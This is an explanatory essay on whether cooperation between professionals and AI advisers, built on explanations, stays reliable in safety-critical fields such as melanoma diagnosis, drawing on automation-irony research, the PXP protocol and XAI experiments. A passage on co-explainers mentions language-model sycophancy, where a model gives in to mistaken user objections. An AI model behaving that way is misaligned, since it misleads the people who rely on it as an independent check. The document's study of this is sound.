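# Does cooperation between people and AI through explanations stay reliable in safety-critical work?

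## The question, its terms and the argument for explanations

When people and AI cooperate in safety-critical work, software gives advice, and a professional judges it and makes the decision. Work is safety-critical if a mistake can kill or injure people or cut off a service they depend on. Examples include medicine, aviation, and the control of power grids and chemical plants. Many advisory systems now give reasons for their advice so that the professional can tell good advice from bad, and a branch of research called explainable AI (XAI) develops ways to produce those reasons. Cooperation that works well at first can work badly years later, because people gain or lose skill, vendors retrain the software, and employers redesign jobs around it.

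*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of software that diagnoses melanoma from magnified photographs of moles and explains its diagnosis. The software marks the region of the mole behind the diagnosis and names the suspicious feature there in terms dermatologists use. In the study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with software that gave only its diagnosis, and later the same images with software that also gave its reasons. Their mean balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of melanomas and of harmless moles that they identified correctly) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

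The gain is real but modest, and it comes from a reader study. Half of the images showed melanomas, whereas most moles in a clinic are benign. The doctors had no patient history. They all saw the plain version first, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the same moles twice, though the researchers think doctors rarely remember such images. Nobody checked later how the same dermatologists were doing.

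Suppose a clinic buys the system. Five years later, the dermatologist has examined many thousands of moles with a diagnosis already on the screen. The vendor has replaced the underlying model several times, and two younger colleagues have never worked without the system. One morning the software misses a melanoma, or the network goes down. Would she notice the miss? Could she run the clinic without the software? Would the reasons it gives still help her tell a good diagnosis from a bad one?

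### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry behind these questions is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote as a psychologist about the process industries, with examples from the flight deck. Her central observation is that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates everything he can and leaves the operator the tasks he could not think how to automate, which tend to be the abnormal and poorly understood cases. The automation also removes the routine work that kept the operator in practice, so the operator is less prepared for these harder cases.

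Bainbridge described how operators lose several kinds of skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Fine timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice when taking over. By then something is wrong with the plant, and the job takes more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people most easily retrieve what they use often. This knowledge grows only through use and feedback on whether an action worked, so she doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. Operators also keep a mental picture of the plant's current state. In manual plants they came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up, but someone who answers a sudden alarm has no time to do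 this. She also pointed out that the automated plants of her day relied on the skill of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have.

Monitoring the machine is difficult. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a source for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. A deeper difficulty is that the owner installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

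Her paper also contains an early argument for explanations and an early doubt about them. She argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement starts. But she also cited memory research suggesting that people remember best what they have had to work to understand, and she wondered how much operators would learn about a process from a display so well designed that they took it in without thinking.

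*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the irony to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own, and warns that new users may never acquire the expertise they need to step in. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats workers' skill as a reserve that a firm has to invest in, because as systems become more reliable, people lose the ability they need when those systems fail.

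Applying Bainbridge's argument to diagnostic software needs some care. Bainbridge's operator mostly watched, whereas a dermatologist using the software still looks at every mole, which is some practice. Studies would need to measure whether looking at a mole with the answer already on the screen maintains skill as well as diagnosing it unaided. The closest clinical evidence cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) is an observational colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which detection without AI declined after hospitals had introduced AI.

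### Reliance, dependence and skill

Reliance means acting on the machine's output. Researchers measure it by behaviour, such as how often a doctor switches to the software's diagnosis after first writing down a different one. Trust is an attitude, which they usually measure by questionnaire. Trust and reliance do not always match, since a doctor may say they doubt the software and still follow it every time.

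Overreliance is accepting the output when it is wrong. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on advisory software for health professionals, links overreliance to automation bias, the human tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. This bias leads to errors of commission, where the doctor follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where the doctor fails to act because no prompt appeared. Omissions are harder to prevent with explanations, because software that misses a melanoma will usually have no explanation to display for it.

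People also make the opposite mistake and overrule correct advice. In their survey of how human-AI teams break down, *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) treat both mistakes as one problem, reliance that does not match what the system can do.

The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the person notices and corrects. Overreliance is the remaining share, so a dermatologist who catches 60% of the machine's errors overrelies on it for the other 40%. Unaided skill is how well the person does the task without the machine.

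Dependence is a stronger condition than reliance. People depend on a system when they can no longer stop relying on it without performance falling below the acceptable level. Suppose two clinics follow their diagnostic software equally often, and each tolerates wrong diagnoses in at most 10% of cases during an outage. If doctors working without the software misdiagnose 8% of cases in the first clinic and 15% in the second, both clinics rely on the software, but only the second depends on it. This difference would not appear in logs of ordinary working days.

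Outcome feedback means learning the right answer after making a decision. In the melanoma case, it comes from the pathologist who examines the biopsied tissue. This feedback is uneven because no pathologist examines a mole that the doctor leaves alone, and a missed melanoma may come to light much later or in another clinic. Bainbridge's point about feedback applies here, since a dermatologist who agrees with the software that a mole is harmless learns nothing that day about whether they were right.

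### What "stable" means

Cooperation is stable when its error rate stays within a set limit over time, even when the machine fails, changes or is unavailable. Somebody has to set the limit, and a cancer clinic will choose a different one from a grid operator. Cooperation can change considerably and still be stable. People's skill may decline, for example, as long as something else, perhaps a second, independent check, keeps the error rate within the limit.

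High average accuracy is a weaker property than reliability. An average reflects only the cases that came up, in the proportions in which they came up, so a record of five years without a software fault contains no information about what happens during one. User trust is even weaker evidence. In an earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations significantly raised dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Their accuracy was also higher than with AI that gave no explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anyone who judged the system by its users' trust would have overestimated how much the explanations helped patients.

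A simple formula keeps these quantities apart. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the catch rate, *w* the rate at which the person wrongly overrides correct advice, *u* the share of time for which the machine is unavailable, and *h* the person's unaided error rate. The team's error rate is then

E = (1 − u)[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w] + u·h

The square bracket covers the time when the machine is running. A case then ends badly if the machine makes an error and the person misses the error, at the rate e(1 − c), or if the machine is right and the person overturns its answer, at the rate (1 − e)w. The last term covers outages, when the person works alone.

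The formula simplifies a great deal. It counts all errors as equally serious, assumes that a person who catches an error then finds the right answer, and assumes that everybody knows when the machine is down. It also treats *c* and *h* as separate variables although they are hardly independent, since a doctor who cannot recognise a certain kind of melanoma unaided will find it hard to notice that the software has missed one.

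In an example with invented numbers, the vendor halves the machine's error rate over five years. Meanwhile, the dermatologist gets out of practice, catches half as large a share of the machine's errors as before, and does nearly twice as badly when working alone.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate (e) | 2% | 1% |
| Catch rate (c) | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong overrides (w) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
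| Time unavailable (u) | 1% | 1% |
| Unaided error rate (h) | 8% | 15% |
| Team error (E) | 1.36% | 1.33% |
| Team error if e jumps to 20% | 8.4% | 14.4% |

In year 1, uncaught machine errors make up 2% × 40% = 0.8% of cases and wrong overrides make up 98% × 0.5% = 0.49%, for a total of 1.29%. Allowing for the hours when the machine is down reduces this to about 1.28%, and the outages add 0.08%. The same calculation for year 5 gives a slightly better result, so an auditor comparing the two records would see a small improvement.

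Then a new camera, a faulty update or a different mix of patients pushes the machine's error rate to 20%. The year-5 team gets 14.4% of cases wrong, whereas the year-1 team would have got 8.4% wrong. For each percentage point added to the machine's error rate, the team's error rate rises by about 0.39 points in year 1 and about 0.69 points in year 5.

This can show up even without a disaster. Suppose the clinic's limit is 2%. In year 1, the team stays within it until the machine's error rate reaches about 3.6%. By year 5, that threshold has fallen to just under 2%. Just reinstalling the year-1 software, which the clinic once used safely, would then put the team over its limit.

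The formula also shows that the person helps while the machine is running only if the errors she catches, e·c, outnumber the correct answers she spoils, (1 − e)w. In year 1 she catches errors in 1.2% of cases and spoils correct answers in 0.49%. In year 5 she catches errors in 0.3% and spoils correct answers in about 0.5%, so on ordinary days the machine would do better without her. This pattern is also common outside invented examples. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* collects cases from radiology, baggage screening and face matching in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone. The melanoma classifier in the 2025 study by Chanda and colleagues reached 86.5% on its internal test set, while dermatologists reached 82.7% with its help and explanations, although the two figures do not come from the same set of images.

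The dermatologist's value lies almost entirely in situations that the year-5 record does not contain, so a manager looking at that record could reasonably question whether she is needed. If the machine's error rate jumps to 20%, she catches its errors in 6% of cases and changes a correct answer to a wrong one in 0.4%.

The invented example assumes that skill falls as the machine improves. Gan and Gan derive the fall from a mathematical model of an organisation that chooses how much practice to pay for. The organisation foresees the loss of skill, but the better its automated checker, the less extra human skill reduces errors while the checker works, so it pays for less practice. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with a highly informative checker detects 99.3% of errors in normal operation, while one with a less informative checker detects 86.8%. When the checker first fails,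 the first organisation detects 21.5% of errors and the second detects 75.0%. Retraining starts at once and the gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods, but this recovery helps only if the failure lasts that long, and it comes too late for the cases handled in the meantime.

They chose those numbers to illustrate a mechanism, not to forecast results for a hospital. The mechanism also has exceptions, since some tools make expert interpretation more valuable. The model adds to Bainbridge's argument by showing that sensible budgeting is enough to produce the irony she described. On average, the better checker lowers the organisation's total cost of maintenance and errors, but it also leaves less expertise in reserve.

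### The argument for explanations

Explanations look like an answer to much of this. If the screen shows why the software suspects melanoma, the dermatologist can check the reason against the mole, reject a bad one, and perhaps stay in practice by doing so. Written out in full, the argument that such cooperation stays reliable has six premises:

1. Explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.
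2. They still do so when time is short, failures are rare and losses are large.
3. People keep enough unaided skill to judge the advice and to take over.
4. Reliance settles at a level where people can still withdraw it.
5. Updates to the machine leave its explanations faithful, meaning that they state what in fact produced the answer, and leave the person's picture of the machine valid.
6. Roles leave someone with the time, the information and the authority to act on a doubt.

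Therefore cooperation stays stable.

The argument holds only if all six premises are true. A reader who gave each premise a 90% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole set only 53%. The premises are not really independent, because lost skill makes it harder to judge explanations and to withdraw reliance, so the figure is only a warning that premises can each be likely without being likely to all be true. A false premise also would not prove that cooperation will fail. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap, and a plant with such a device may stay within its limit whatever its operators have forgotten, but the device would then be keeping it safe, not the explanations.

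US law already builds on premise 1 by treating reviewable reasons as grounds for lighter oversight. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some advisory software for clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets the clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation and so not rely primarily on it. The melanoma system would not qualify, because software that analyses medical images remains a device however good its explanations are. The FDA's position gives less support to premise 2. The agency does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has still not defined when a decision is "time-critical".

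Regulators of older technologies do not take premise 3 for granted. Under US rules cited by Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator keeps active status only by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter, and an airline pilot may serve only after making three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. These rules ensure a minimum amount of practice but do not measure skill. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that it does not specify how those people are to maintain their competence once AI does the routine work.

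Premise 4 is hard to secure because people can become dependent without ever deciding to. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while the skill erodes as these acts accumulate. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use a mathematical model to show how short-run gains can mask such a long-run loss. People do sometimes resist dependence. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

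The melanoma research illustrates what premise 5 requires. Between their two studies, Chanda and colleagues changed the classifier, and its balanced accuracy rose from 81% to 86.5%. They gave the diagnosis its own output layer and trained it partly on images for which no expert had marked any reasons. They also changed the display, which had shown every reason the software produced, to show only the one with the highest confidence. These were sensible improvements, but a dermatologist who had learned from the earlier version that a doubtful diagnosis comes with several weak reasons would have had to unlearn that. And a diagnosis trained partly apart from its stated reasons can, in principle, diverge from them.

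Premise 6 concerns the step from noticing an error to acting on it. Ahmed and colleagues describe workplaces where nobody is sure whether the person or the system has the final say, and jobs that efficiency drives have reduced to clicking a button. A dermatologist in such a job might see that the marked region contains nothing suspicious. But if she has two minutes per patient, no access to the earlier photographs and no authority to depart from the software's diagnosis, her doubt does not lead to a correction, so it does not count towards the catch rate in the formula.

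## What makes cooperation explanation-driven

Software can advise a dermatologist about a mole in several ways. The simplest is to display only "melanoma". If she disagrees, she has nothing to examine except the mole she has already looked at. If it is accurate, a confidence score such as 87% helps her decide which moles deserve a second look, but not what to look for. The system that Chanda and colleagues tested also gives its reasons, so she has a specific claim to check. If that claim is wrong, she can overrule the software but can't send her objection back, so it may make the same mistake again for the same reason.

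Cooperation is explanation-driven when a person and a machine exchange reasons as well as answers, and use the reasons to decide whose answer to adopt. The melanoma system only partly meets this definition, because it gives reasons in one direction only. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) calls this "one-shot explainability" and compares it to a car that displays its speed in furlongs per fortnight and does nothing when the driver brakes.

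### Michie's human window

Researchers wanted intelligible machines long before modern AI. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) wanted learning programs to produce information that users could understand, as well as information that was more accurate or cheaper. His term "human window" means the range of representations a person can follow, given how much a brain can store and compute.

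His favourite example of a program outside the window was a chess table. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that played the ending of king and queen against king and rook. The computer had worked out what to do in every possible position and stored the results. International Masters took the side with the queen and repeatedly failed to force the win, because the program defended in ways that looked absurd to them, such as moving its king and rook apart. They wanted to know its strategy, but even Thompson could only tell them that the move was in the table.

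Michie then imagined two supervisors watching an automated factory or air defence system do something equally strange. They must decide whether to intervene, but they cannot tell a malfunction from a brilliant move. He concluded that a machine's decisions must be "not only scrutable but refutable". A supervisor who can read a machine's reason but has no way to show when it is wrong is little better off than the chess masters.

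In 1988 Michie sorted machine learning into three grades by what the designer requires of the system. A weak system, which may be extremely accurate, only has to improve its own performance from data. A strong system must also communicate what it has learned in a form people can follow. An ultra-strong system must also teach people to perform better themselves, so readable text alone does not qualify a system for this grade. Only an ultra-strong system would counteract the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

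### The PXP protocol

Michie's scheme covers only communication from the machine to the person. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) extends it to both directions with a protocol called PXP, a set of rules for which message may follow which. In PXP, the person and the machine each have a model of the subject. Each can use its model to predict an answer and explain it, and can learn by changing the model. Each also compares answers with a test called MATCH and explanations with a test called AGREE. For diagnoses, MATCH can simply check whether the two are the same. AGREE is harder to define, especially for explanations in ordinary language, and may itself need a trained model.

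A session concerns one case, such as one X-ray. One party opens it with an INIT message containing its answer and its reasons. The other works out its own answer and reasons, applies the two tests and replies according to the result:

| | Reasons agree | Reasons differ |
|---|---|---|
| Answers match | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| Answers differ | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

When the parties agree on either the answer or the reasons but not both, the receiver first tries to update its model from the message. If the updated model produces an answer and reasons that both fit the sender's, the receiver replies with REVISE. Otherwise it replies with REFUTE. Every reply includes the receiver's current answer and reasons, so a refutation gives a counter-argument. After complete agreement or complete disagreement, the receiver replies without changing its model.

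Either party may end the session, but two stubborn parties could refute each other forever. Baskar and colleagues prove that messages between compatible parties, which apply the same standards when they compare answers and reasons, cannot cycle through different types. One type can still repeat without limit, so a modified version, PXP(k), allows each such repetition at most k times. Every session between compatible parties then ends. It may still end in disagreement, and the protocol has no rule for whose answer then counts, so a hospital has to supply one.

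The protocol is meant to detect intelligibility, and Baskar and colleagues start from six axioms, three for each direction of explanation. An explanation is intelligible to the party receiving it if that party ratifies it, refutes it or performs better because of it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since someone may understand an explanation and do nothing.

The formal definition is narrower. A session is one-way intelligible for the person if she sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and no REJECT, and for the machine if its messages meet the same condition. It is two-way intelligible if both do. A REFUTE alone satisfies an axiom but not this definition, because it does not show whether the sender understood a proof and disagrees with it or could not follow it.

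### A chest X-ray and a machine that could not reply

Baskar and colleagues apply the protocol to an existing system that looks for Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Neural networks estimate how likely various findings are, a decision tree turns the estimates into a verdict, and the explanation lists the steps the tree followed. For one image the verdict was "not Covid". The networks had estimated a high probability of an enlarged heart and low probabilities of air-space opacification (a pale patch where the lung should hold air), emphysema, a collapsed lung and fibrosis. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation did not mention an opacification in the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid.

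In PXP terms, the machine sent INIT and the radiologist sent REFUTE. The exchange stopped there because the system had no means of receiving a reply. In a full exchange, the machine would have added the radiologist's answer and reasons to its data and tried to learn from them. If the changed model then agreed with his answer and his reasons, the machine would have sent REVISE, he would have sent RATIFY, and the session would have been two-way intelligible. If not, the machine would have sent its own REFUTE. Srinvasan and colleagues, who discuss the same image, add that he would also have to mark the opacification on the X-ray to give the machine a usable counterexample.

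The radiologist assessed 30 images in this way, and Baskar and colleagues counted 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and 2 rejections. Three of the refutations should have been rejections under their own rules, which call for REJECT when the answer is wrong and the reason is faulty. In another four, the radiologist was unsure about the diagnosis, which a yes-or-no MATCH test cannot record.

The radiologist's judgements fit the hope that explanations help people spot wrong diagnoses. He found fault with the reasons for all nine diagnoses he thought wrong or doubtful, but for only four of the 21 he thought correct. However, he may have doubted a diagnosis first and then found fault with its reasons. Srinvasan and colleagues also report that a second radiologist refuted different explanations.

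The same 30 images also show how much the result depends on the definition of intelligibility. In 2022 Srinvasan and colleagues counted as intelligible the 13 explanations that the radiologist faulted, because he had understood them well enough to object, and drew no conclusion about the other 17. The later definition counts only those 17. Under that definition, the share of intelligible sessions measures how often the radiologist agreed with the machine, not how often he caught its errors. In this example it excludes all five diagnoses he thought wrong, which are among the 13.

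PEIRS, a tool from the early 1990s, interpreted laboratory results for a pathologist and showed the rules behind each interpretation. When he refuted an interpretation, it changed its rules to fit his correction. It grew from about 200 rules to 950 in some 120 working days, and the pathologist, who had no programming background, added all the new rules through these exchanges. PEIRS was right for the right reasons in about 92% of cases and interpreted around 500 reports a day. A commercial successor built on the same principle was handling about 8,000 reports a day when its use ended in October 2022.

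So people and machines can exchange reasons in routine clinical work for many years. But the pathologist's judgment always took precedence over that of PEIRS. As Srinivasan and colleagues point out, PEIRS could never infer anything he would not have inferred, so he could not learn from it, although it could reduce his fatigue. Its quality depended on his skill, and the figures do not show how well he would have interpreted the results without it.

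### The protocol with a language model

Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, built a working version of PXP around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model. In one task, the system diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. No radiologists were available, so the study used a database of expert diagnoses and reports instead. In the other task, the system proposed ways to synthesise 20 small molecules, and a chemist from the research team assessed them. Two chemists with different levels of training then worked through 20 sessions each under looser conditions. A second language model performed the machine's AGREE test by judging whether two explanations were consistent. A session could contain at most ten messages.

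In the X-ray task, 19 of 20 sessions were two-way intelligible (the median of five runs), compared with 18 of 20 in the first molecule test, and 19 and 17 for the two chemists. Some of this success comes from the set-up, because the program did not allow REJECT until a session had reached a minimum number of messages. Early disagreement on both the answer and the reasons therefore led to REVISE or REFUTE. After that, a single RATIFY was enough to make the session intelligible for the human side.

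Mestha and colleagues also tested a stricter standard modelled on Michie's top grade. A session is ultra-strong for the person if she only ratifies or revises, and revises at least once. No session in any setting met this standard. The database could not have met it because nobody updated it, but the chemists were free to revise. Fifteen of the 20 X-ray sessions met the corresponding standard for the machine. Even this standard is much weaker than Michie's, because a person can change her mind once without getting better at the job.

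The runs with the two chemists also showed that sessions can count as intelligible for the machine without a matching improvement in its performance. In the controlled runs, the model revised its answer only if the revision raised its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and its performance rose as sessions grew longer. The researchers dropped this check in the runs with the chemists. Mestha and colleagues call the mismatch between intelligibility and performance "paradoxical", but it is less surprising if the model was accepting corrections without getting better at the task.

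### What the messages leave out

*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent communication protocols, overstates what PXP can do by describing it as a way to measure the degree of mutual understanding. Quite different events can leave the same record, so the record is not enough to establish that degree.

A radiologist at the end of a long shift might click "agree" without reading the machine's reasons. The protocol assumes that she has formed her own diagnosis and reasons and compared them with the machine's. Even if she hasn't, her click produces a RATIFY tag, and the session counts as intelligible. For the tag to be meaningful, a clinic would need to have her commit to a diagnosis and a reason before she sees the machine's.

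Persuasion is harder to detect. Suppose she correctly suspects Covid, reads the machine's reasons and changes her mind. The messages run INIT, REVISE, RATIFY, the same sequence Baskar and colleagues use to illustrate a "helpful machine" that teaches the person. Their proof that the protocol satisfies the axioms assumes that anyone who accepts the other side's answer and reasons has improved. When the machine is wrong, accepting its answer is overreliance. Only experiments with known right answers can show whether explanations correct people more often than they mislead them.

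An explanation can also be intelligible without being faithful. It may sound plausible although something else produced the answer. The text in the Covid system lists steps that the decision tree actually took, so it is faithful to that part of the system. This helped the radiologist see where an error might be. The tree had relied on a low probability of opacification, but he saw an opacification. If he was right, the fault lay in the network that estimated the probability. If another program had written the reasons afterwards to suit the verdict, it might have produced a fluent paragraph about the enlarged heart, which he could have accepted or refuted without learning where the error came from.

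Baskar and colleagues recognise this weakness in explanations generated after the fact, since the model that supplies the explanation is usually not the one that made the prediction. Their protocol does not protect against it, because AGREE compares one party's reasons with the other's, never with the process that led to the answer. Measurements on current models are needed to establish how often their stated reasons are unfaithful.

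Finally, both parties may make the same mistake. If the machine and the radiologist both overlook a faint opacification, they will give the same wrong answer for the same reasons, and the session will end in ratification. This counts as an uncaught machine error in the formula for the team's error rate, but it looks like a perfect exchange in the log. Baskar and colleagues prove that agreement between compatible parties guarantees a correct answer if one of them already has it from an "oracle", a source that is never wrong, and if MATCH is transitive (if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c). Without an oracle, the parties can agree on a wrong answer. The nearest equivalent in a clinic is outcome feedback, which is often slow or expensive, so people consult each other and the machine instead.

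A PXP log can show that a person and a machine exchanged reasons and how each responded, but not that the exchange caught the machine's errors. It also cannot predict whether the cooperation will stay reliable, because PXP's definitions apply to single sessions, and a team may keep producing intelligible sessions while the person's skill fades.

### Explanation as a continuing dialogue

Herrera, García and colleagues (2026) propose in *Co-Explainers* that explanation should continue for as long as people use a system. Many of the harms they consider come from breakdowns in how people and AI work together, such as misplaced reliance or decisions that nobody can contest. These can build up over many interactions even when the model is accurate, and a fixed explanation cannot respond to them. So their "co-explainer" gives its reasons, takes questions and objections, updates its explanation,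 and passes disputed cases to whoever has the authority to decide them. It also keeps the original output and a log of any challenge for later review. For example, a doctor might ask why the system ruled out Covid and what finding would have changed that conclusion, while an auditor would get the decision logs.

Herrera and colleagues also see a danger that PXP does not address. A machine that revises whenever the user objects can produce a flawless two-way exchange just by giving in. Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are mistaken, a tendency known as sycophancy. Herrera and colleagues propose that the system respond to an objection by showing further evidence, stating its uncertainty or calling in a human reviewer, rather than by changing its conclusion to please the user. This would preserve the machine's value as a second opinion, but someone would have to decide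 which objections should change the model. PEIRS did not need this step because the pathologist was right by definition.

Parts of such a dialogue already exist. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models answer a human planner's questions about why goals conflict, and compared it with fixed-template explanations in a user study. *Co-Explainers* is a position paper without experiments. Its central claim, stated as a hypothesis, is that repeated explanation suited to each person's role reduces harm better than transparency alone. To test it, Herrera and colleagues want researchers to follow how users change over many interactions, including whether they come to rely on the system too much.

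## Whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad

Many experiments have compared people who see an AI's explanations with people who don't, on cases where the researchers know the right answers. The results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments make different comparisons.

Suppose a dermatologist diagnoses 75% of moles correctly on her own, 80% when she sees the software's diagnosis, and 81% when she also sees its reasons, while the software alone diagnoses 86% correctly. With explained advice, she does 6 points better than she does alone, which researchers call augmentation. But she does 5 points worse than the software, so the team doesn't achieve synergy, which requires beating the better of the two working alone. Someone could truthfully present the same result as a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. The explanations account for only 1 of the 6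 points, because the diagnosis alone already adds 5.

Even that point would not establish premise 1, which claims that explanations help her tell right advice from wrong. Suppose the software is right about 85 of 100 moles. When she sees only its diagnosis, she accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. When it also gives reasons, she finds it more persuasive, and both figures rise by 5 percentage points. Her accuracy goes up from 82.5% to 86%, but the share of the software's mistakes she catches falls from 40% to 35%. Her accuracy improves because she accepts more advice from software that is usually right, and the gain lasts only as long as the software stays that good. To test premise 1, researchers have to look separately at the cases in which the software was wrong.

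### Explanations that persuade

By 2021 several studies had found that people make better decisions when a machine explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that in almost all of these studies the machine alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the machine 75% and the machine alone 87%. When the machine is so much more accurate than people, anything that makes them follow it more often can improve their decisions, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

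The researchers picked tasks on which the machine was about as accurate as people. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The machine was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The study recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the machine's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer, and for the LSAT it was a short argument written by a person. Some versions also explained the runner-up answer, either always or only when the machine's confidence was low. After each item, everyone learned whether they had been right.

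On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the machine's answer and confidence score, which was also better than the machine alone. With highlighted words added, they scored 88%. In every task, people and the machine together did better than either alone, but no kind of explanation, even one written by an expert, significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence score.

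That average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the machine's top answer raised people's accuracy when the machine was right and lowered it when the machine was wrong. But on the book reviews, the highlighting raised accuracy by 5% when the machine was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the machine's errors were probably easy to see.

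Comparing explanations with confidence scores was a hard test for explanations, because a score already flags doubtful answers. The comparison matters to a clinic because a score is easier to display than an explanation.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the LSAT data to find out what was going wrong. A person can follow the AI too often, or about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Suppose a dermatologist and her software disagree about 20 moles, and the software is right about 12 of them. If she sides with it 12 times, as often as she should, but it is right in only 7 of those cases, she makes 10 correct diagnoses. She would have made 12 by always following it.

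Guo and colleagues measured both kinds of loss against an ideal decision-maker who uses the same information as well as possible. The LSAT participants followed the machine too often, but this caused only a small loss. Most of their loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce it. Warning them to trust the machine less would therefore have helped little.

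In this framework, the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because it is derived from the case and the machine's recommendation, and she already has both. If explanations help real people, it must be because they make that information easier to use.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) focuses on how much easier an explanation makes the work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh effort against benefits, not necessarily consciously, and that overreliance is therefore not an unavoidable bias. A person can accept the machine's answer without effort, do the task herself, or use the machine's explanation to check its answer. She will check if that takes little effort or if she would lose a lot by making a mistake. The researchers argue that earlier experiments found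 no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

Five studies used mazes to test whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. A simulated AI proposed one of four exits and was right 80% of the time, roughly as often as people in pilot studies. The explanation was a line drawn from the start to the proposed exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Participants were told whether their answers were right only during training. The studies had 731 participants in total, and Studies 2 and 3 reused data from earlier ones.

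| Study | New participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze; exit alone or exit with a drawn route | The route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), with no clear effect in smaller ones |
| 2 | 170 | Drawn route or written directions ("left, up, right") | Less overreliance with the drawn route in medium and large mazes |
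| 3 | 31 | How obvious the display made a mistake | No overreliance among the 15 people whose route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Difficulty of the maze and of the explanation | People put a higher value on explanations in harder mazes, and on ones that were easier to follow |

The written directions gave the same route as the line but did no better than showing the exit alone. So to help, an explanation had to save people work as well as be correct and complete.

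In the bonus study, if the machine is wrong one time in five, someone who checks every answer and fixes the mistakes gains an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one. If the machine is wrong only one time in a hundred, checking gains them half a cent per maze even at the higher bonus. Rare failures and time pressure therefore discourage checking even when the explanations are good.

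These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance. But a maze is close to the best possible case, because the explanation works as a proof. Anyone who can see a line cross a wall knows the answer is wrong, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with such a line. A dermatologist can check whether a mole really has the feature the software names, but the software may be right about the feature and still wrong about whether the mole is a melanoma. Checking also takes much of the expertise she would need to diagnose the mole herself.

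Explanations can also produce large gains outside mazes. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that in a manufacturing task the median error rate was five times lower with explained advice than with unexplained advice. But one result is weak evidence about the typical effect, and pooling many studies gives a better estimate.

### What the pooled studies show

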